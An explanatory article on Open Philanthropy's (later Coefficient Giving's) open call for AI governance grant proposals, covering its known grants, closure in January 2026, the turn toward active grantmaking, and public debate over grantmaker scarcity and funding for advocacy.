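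The labels are incomplete, but relying on them is safer than sorting grants by subject. Sorting by subject would wrongly put the Rutgers paper under the governance call, which asked for research on the paper's question in its sixth area. It might also wrongly put Speculative Technologies' leadership programme under capacity-building.

### The gaps in the public record

Some grants that began with the call may have no public page. Berger said in March 2025 that Open Philanthropy's database generally left out money from donors other than Good Ventures, because the organisation did not want to take undue credit for their giving or cause confusion with Good Ventures' grants. He acknowledged that the database gave an "increasingly inaccurate picture" of the organisation's work. It also duplicated Good Ventures' own database almost entirely, and he was considering retiring it.

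If Good Ventures had declined the Canadian group's proposal and one of the other donors had paid for it on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, the call would have worked as intended, but the grant would probably not appear in either database. If Good Ventures and another donor had each paid half, a reader would see only a $300,000 grant for a $600,000 project.

The missing grants are also likely to differ from the visible ones, because they would include any right-of-centre advocacy that did not suit Good Ventures and that another donor paid for. The four labelled grants are therefore not enough to tell whether the call reached across the political spectrum, as Open Philanthropy intended.

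The four grants also provide little information about the call's later months. All four seem to date from the first ten of the eighteen months it was open. An application could take half a year to result in a payment, so many of those sent in the second half of 2025 would have led to grants only in 2026.

Coefficient Giving has not published a full list of the grants it made through the call, their total value or the share of applicants who succeeded. In its closing notice, it wrote that it was "excited about the applications we've funded thus far", but did not give the number funded. Calculating an acceptance rate would also require the number of expressions of interest, ideally with applicants rejected after the one-hour form counted separately from those who went on to write a full proposal.

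## Demand, closure and reception

Open Philanthropy hoped to keep the call open indefinitely. It did not know how many people would apply because the programme was new, and it warned that it might have to temporarily stop accepting expressions of interest if its staff could not evaluate them properly.

Anyone could apply at any time, and Open Philanthropy planned to answer every expression of interest, so staff had little control over their workload. A surge of weak applications would take up their time even if none led to a grant.

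On 14 April 2025 Open Philanthropy closed a separate call for better ways to test what AI models can do, and invited people with suitable proposals to send them to the governance call instead. In a job advertisement from the same year, it described an eleven-person governance team that aimed to give out hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Even $200 million would come to about $18 million per person. The four grants known to have come from the call average about $450,000. The team needed much larger grants to reach its target, because at that average each member would have had to complete 40 grants a year, and a single investigation usually took one to three months.

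The call closed on 25 January 2026. Coefficient Giving still expected to give more to AI governance that year, but wanted its staff to spend more time finding and filling gaps in the field. It thought it would probably open more governance calls, but had not decided when.

### The case for active grantmaking

Coefficient Giving's staff call this change a move from passive to active grantmaking. Passive grantmaking means judging the applications and renewals that arrive, such as the Canadian group's plan for auditing the security of model weights. In active grantmaking, staff work out what the field lacks and recruit someone to supply it. For example, a staff member might notice that nobody independent does such audits, sketch an organisation that would, and persuade an experienced security auditor to leave a job and found it.

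Active and passive grantmaking overlap in practice. An investigator can reshape an unsolicited proposal, and a funder that writes a call around particular missing projects is doing some active grantmaking. The governance call was close to the passive end because its six areas were broad.

Muehlhauser gave his reasons on 13 May 2026 in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026), a recruitment post on the EA Forum. He wrote that his team had received no good applications to fill some important gaps, such as a credible scorecard of AI companies, technology for verifying international agreements, and more specialised outside auditors. The call had listed outside audits as a suggested topic since July 2024, but in eighteen months it had apparently not produced enough of them. The call's design may have been partly responsible, because Open Philanthropy had discouraged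 proposals for new organisations with broad aims, and filling some of these gaps may require such an organisation.

His other reason was that staff time had become scarcer than money. He expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient Giving hired one person fewer, most of that money would usually go unspent for another year. Hazell, who left the team in early 2026, had regularly seen it reject or delay proposals that might have met its standard, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them.

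Active grantmaking takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications, so a shortage of staff does not by itself favour it. Suppose an investigator can direct $4 million in a month by judging applications, or $1 million by helping to create a new organisation. Creating the organisation is the better use of that month only if each dollar given to it does more than four times as much good as a dollar given to applicants.

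Berger argued in March 2026 that new grantees can be worth the effort because they keep growing. His main example of an early bet was MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Open Philanthropy gave it $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project run by students. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now trains around 100 people at a time, several times a year. But the students came up with the idea themselves, so MATS shows the value of funding small projects early more than the value of a funder inventing them.

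Muehlhauser also linked the change to his team's growing belief that transformative AI may arrive soon. If it does, the gaps are more urgent, but a new organisation would have less time to hire people and become useful. An existing group with a sound proposal could start sooner.

The technical AI safety team simplified how it approved grants under its own detailed call, an alternative to closing a call when staff were short. In 2025 the team gave $157 million through more than 200 grants, over three times its 2024 total, and Berger credited part of the increase to the call. The team also had an advantage because researchers in its field could work from a list of well-defined problems, whereas many of the gaps in governance needed a founder. Berger expected some teams to concentrate on incoming proposals in 2026 and others on starting new organisations.

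### Objections to the staffing argument

Readers of lukeprog's post doubted that grantmakers were so scarce. Marcus Abramovitch estimated that about 1,400 people worked full-time on AI safety and about 50 made grants, or 28 people for each grantmaker. At ten people per organisation, each grantmaker would have about three organisations, which he thought they should be able to handle easily. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was too low and that it was more useful to count the people who could work in the field if someone funded them. Abramovitch was unconvinced and wrote that if money was plentiful and projects were scarce, perhaps some grantmakers should run projects instead.

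Scott Alexander, who writes a widely read blog and sometimes recommends grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, asked why any money should go unspent. He named five organisations, including MATS and the evaluator METR, that he thought could each use another $10 million well. The fund hires people temporarily, and within a month or two they direct millions of dollars to groups like these. Alexander reasoned that if this works, Coefficient Giving could do it too, and that if grantmaking takes rare skill, the Survival and Flourishing Fund may be doing harm.

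Muehlhauser answered that a good organisation can have a funding gap for several reasons. It may want to depend less on Coefficient Giving, or extra money might do some good there but less than it would elsewhere. Coefficient Giving may also have funded it recently and lack the time to check whether it now needs more, or its grant may not be up for renewal yet. He said his team would probably spend most of its new staff time on strategy and active grantmaking, which take much longer than responding to applications.

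The first two reasons are good answers to Alexander. The others amount to an admission that worthwhile grants were waiting for someone to look at them. A commenter named Buhl suggested that Coefficient Giving could investigate grants less thoroughly instead of hiring more people. Hazell replied in June that, as far as he could tell, funders in the field were already less demanding about investigations than they had been a year earlier.

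The argument about hiring was more bitter. Alexander had asked Hazell why charities could not recruit some of the many bright young people who wanted such work, and had understood him to say that grantmakers needed about six years' experience. Alexander wanted job advertisements to state this so that thousands of people would not apply in vain. Muehlhauser disagreed with that requirement, pointing out that his team had hired Hazell, Trevor Levin and others straight from university or graduate school, and that they had soon directed large sums. He and Hazell said that experienced managers were harder to find.

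Muehlhauser wrote that Coefficient Giving had extended the application deadline because too few people had applied. In June a commenter posted what appeared to be the rejection email for the same jobs, which put the number of applications at more than 1,500. Several readers concluded that Coefficient Giving had created the shortage by setting its standards too high. The figure does show that the shortage was of applicants Coefficient Giving considered good enough, though not how many of the applicants could do the job. Muehlhauser had defended the high standard partly because managers' time was scarce. Another reader, Robi Rahman, suggested hiring more managers.

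Aaron Scher raised the most important doubt in July. He thought that Coefficient Giving had plenty of money but few strong applicants, and that more grantmakers would help only if active grantmaking worked. He expected active grantmaking to be very hard and had seen no evidence that justified confidence in it. Muehlhauser had reported "strong success" without naming the organisations his team had started, so outsiders cannot compare those organisations' results with the results of grants made through the call.

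### Developments after the closure

In March 2026 Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because he would put long-term growth first if he had to choose. But according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published around September 2026, the organisation expected to commit more than $1 billion to "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding" in 2026, up from $351 million in 2025 and $168 million in 2024.

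It is unclear how much of this money, if any, is for governance. The description of the totals doesn't mention governance, but one of its examples is a grant of $68 million to the research group Epoch AI, recommended by Muehlhauser and his colleague Catherine Brewer. Muehlhauser's forecast in May, of about $1 billion from Good Ventures in 2026, covered AI grants in general. Neither figure is specific enough to show whether governance funding grew faster or more slowly after the call closed.

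Individual grants became far larger than those known to have come from the call. Coefficient Giving gave $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation for research on AI alignment, which is almost 90 times the four labelled governance grants combined. It also made decisions faster. A typical grant now needed active approval from only one person besides the investigator, and Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman twelve days after the first conversation. This partly met critics' request for lighter investigations, at least for grants that staff thought were clearly good. Coefficient Giving still described staff time as the main limit on its work.

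Coefficient Giving also split responsibility for AI governance between two teams. Its *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced on 9 July that Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, would build a separate team for US AI policy. The team led by Muehlhauser, who had helped to recruit Watney, became "AI Governance & International Policy". It might still make some US grants, but Coefficient Giving hoped Watney would eventually take over all of them. A future call on the original six areas would therefore involve both teams.

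Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind with its September update to look for people who could found ambitious AI safety projects, especially staff at frontier AI companies. The project is open to people who want to build a large new organisation, whom the governance call had discouraged, but it is less obviously suited to a university that wants $300,000 a year for a policy study.

Coefficient Giving does not appear to have opened another general call on AI governance since January. The Canadian group would now have to attract a grantmaker's attention, turn its audit into something ambitious enough for Tailwind, or go to another funder. Berger had warned against the "strategic funder" trap, in which a funder thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors. An open call offers some protection against this because it lets strangers propose projects the staff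 have not thought of.

### Reception of the call

The call prompted almost no public debate. Hazell's announcement received 73 points on the EA Forum and two responses: a reader's suggestion that he explain what "RFP" stood for, and the forum's automatic summary. By comparison, Alexander's comment on the shortage of grantmakers received 158 points, more than the post he was replying to.

Applicants have said little in public about their experience. Some may not have wanted to criticise the largest funder in their field, and those who were rejected at the first stage usually had no feedback to discuss. Most criticism is about open calls in general or Open Philanthropy's wider giving on AI policy.

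One objection to open calls is that they require the same person to notice a gap, design a project to fill it and be able to run it. Someone who has a good idea but does not want to lead an organisation has little reason to apply. The Institute for Progress separates these tasks in its Launch Sequence programme, which pays $10,000 for each project proposal it publishes and then helps find funding and a leader. However, a recruited founder may lose interest in somebody else's plan, whereas people who propose their own projects have already shown that they want to do them.

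Jason Green-Lowe, who directed the Center for AI Policy, criticised how Open Philanthropy judged applications. He wanted funders to score proposals against written criteria with a set number of points for each, as he had done when assessing programmes for homeless people. Open Philanthropy had published criteria for the governance call but no weights. One grantmaker objected that applicants would chase points, for example by arranging hundreds of useless meetings with congressional staff. Green-Lowe replied that a funder could also score the quality of the meetings, and could overrule the total if it explained why. His idea seems reasonable for the full proposal stage, since rejected applicants would have learned more from six scores without comments than most of them did.

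Green-Lowe's main complaint was that funders preferred research to advocacy. He estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and thought many good ideas were going unused because nobody was promoting them to legislators. His organisation lobbied Congress for binding AI safety laws on a budget of about $1.6 million a year. In May 2025 he wrote that it had held 406 meetings with congressional offices and persuaded three of them to strengthen draft bills, none of which passed. He also wrote that it had only $150,000 left. It had approached eight funders and individuals without success, including Open Philanthropy, and later closed.

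It is not known whether the Center applied through the call. Open Philanthropy told the Center that the bar was especially high for 501(c)(4) organisations like it, which can lobby freely but whose donors get less favourable tax treatment. Open Philanthropy also had doubts about the Center's lobbying record. Tristan Williams, who worked at the Center, agreed that funders set the bar for advocacy too high, but came to believe that the Center's own mistakes, such as hiring too quickly, had mattered more than he first thought.

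Open Philanthropy supported some advocacy. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* quotes Williams as saying that Open Philanthropy made large grants to Americans for Responsible Innovation for both lobbying and charitable work. Open Philanthropy's 2025 job advertisement also sought people for "U.S. AI policy engagement and advocacy". But the request for proposals leaned towards research, which it described in far more detail than any other kind of project. This emphasis would have been easier to defend in 2020, when Muehlhauser's team was often unsure which policies would help, than in 2025, when several detailed proposals needed support.

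Other critics thought Open Philanthropy already had too much political influence. Sumability's *Silicon Valley Billionaires Fund AI Fellows in Government to Influence Policy*, which summarizes press reports from before the call, mentions ethics experts' concern that fellows funded by Open Philanthropy were helping to draft legislation. It also mentions supporters' reply that the fellows supplied technical knowledge the government lacked. The criticism may have added to the problem Green-Lowe described. A government relations specialist commented under Green-Lowe's post that such coverage had made it riskier for prominent donors to support federal policy work, but did not know whether it had influenced any of the Center's funders.
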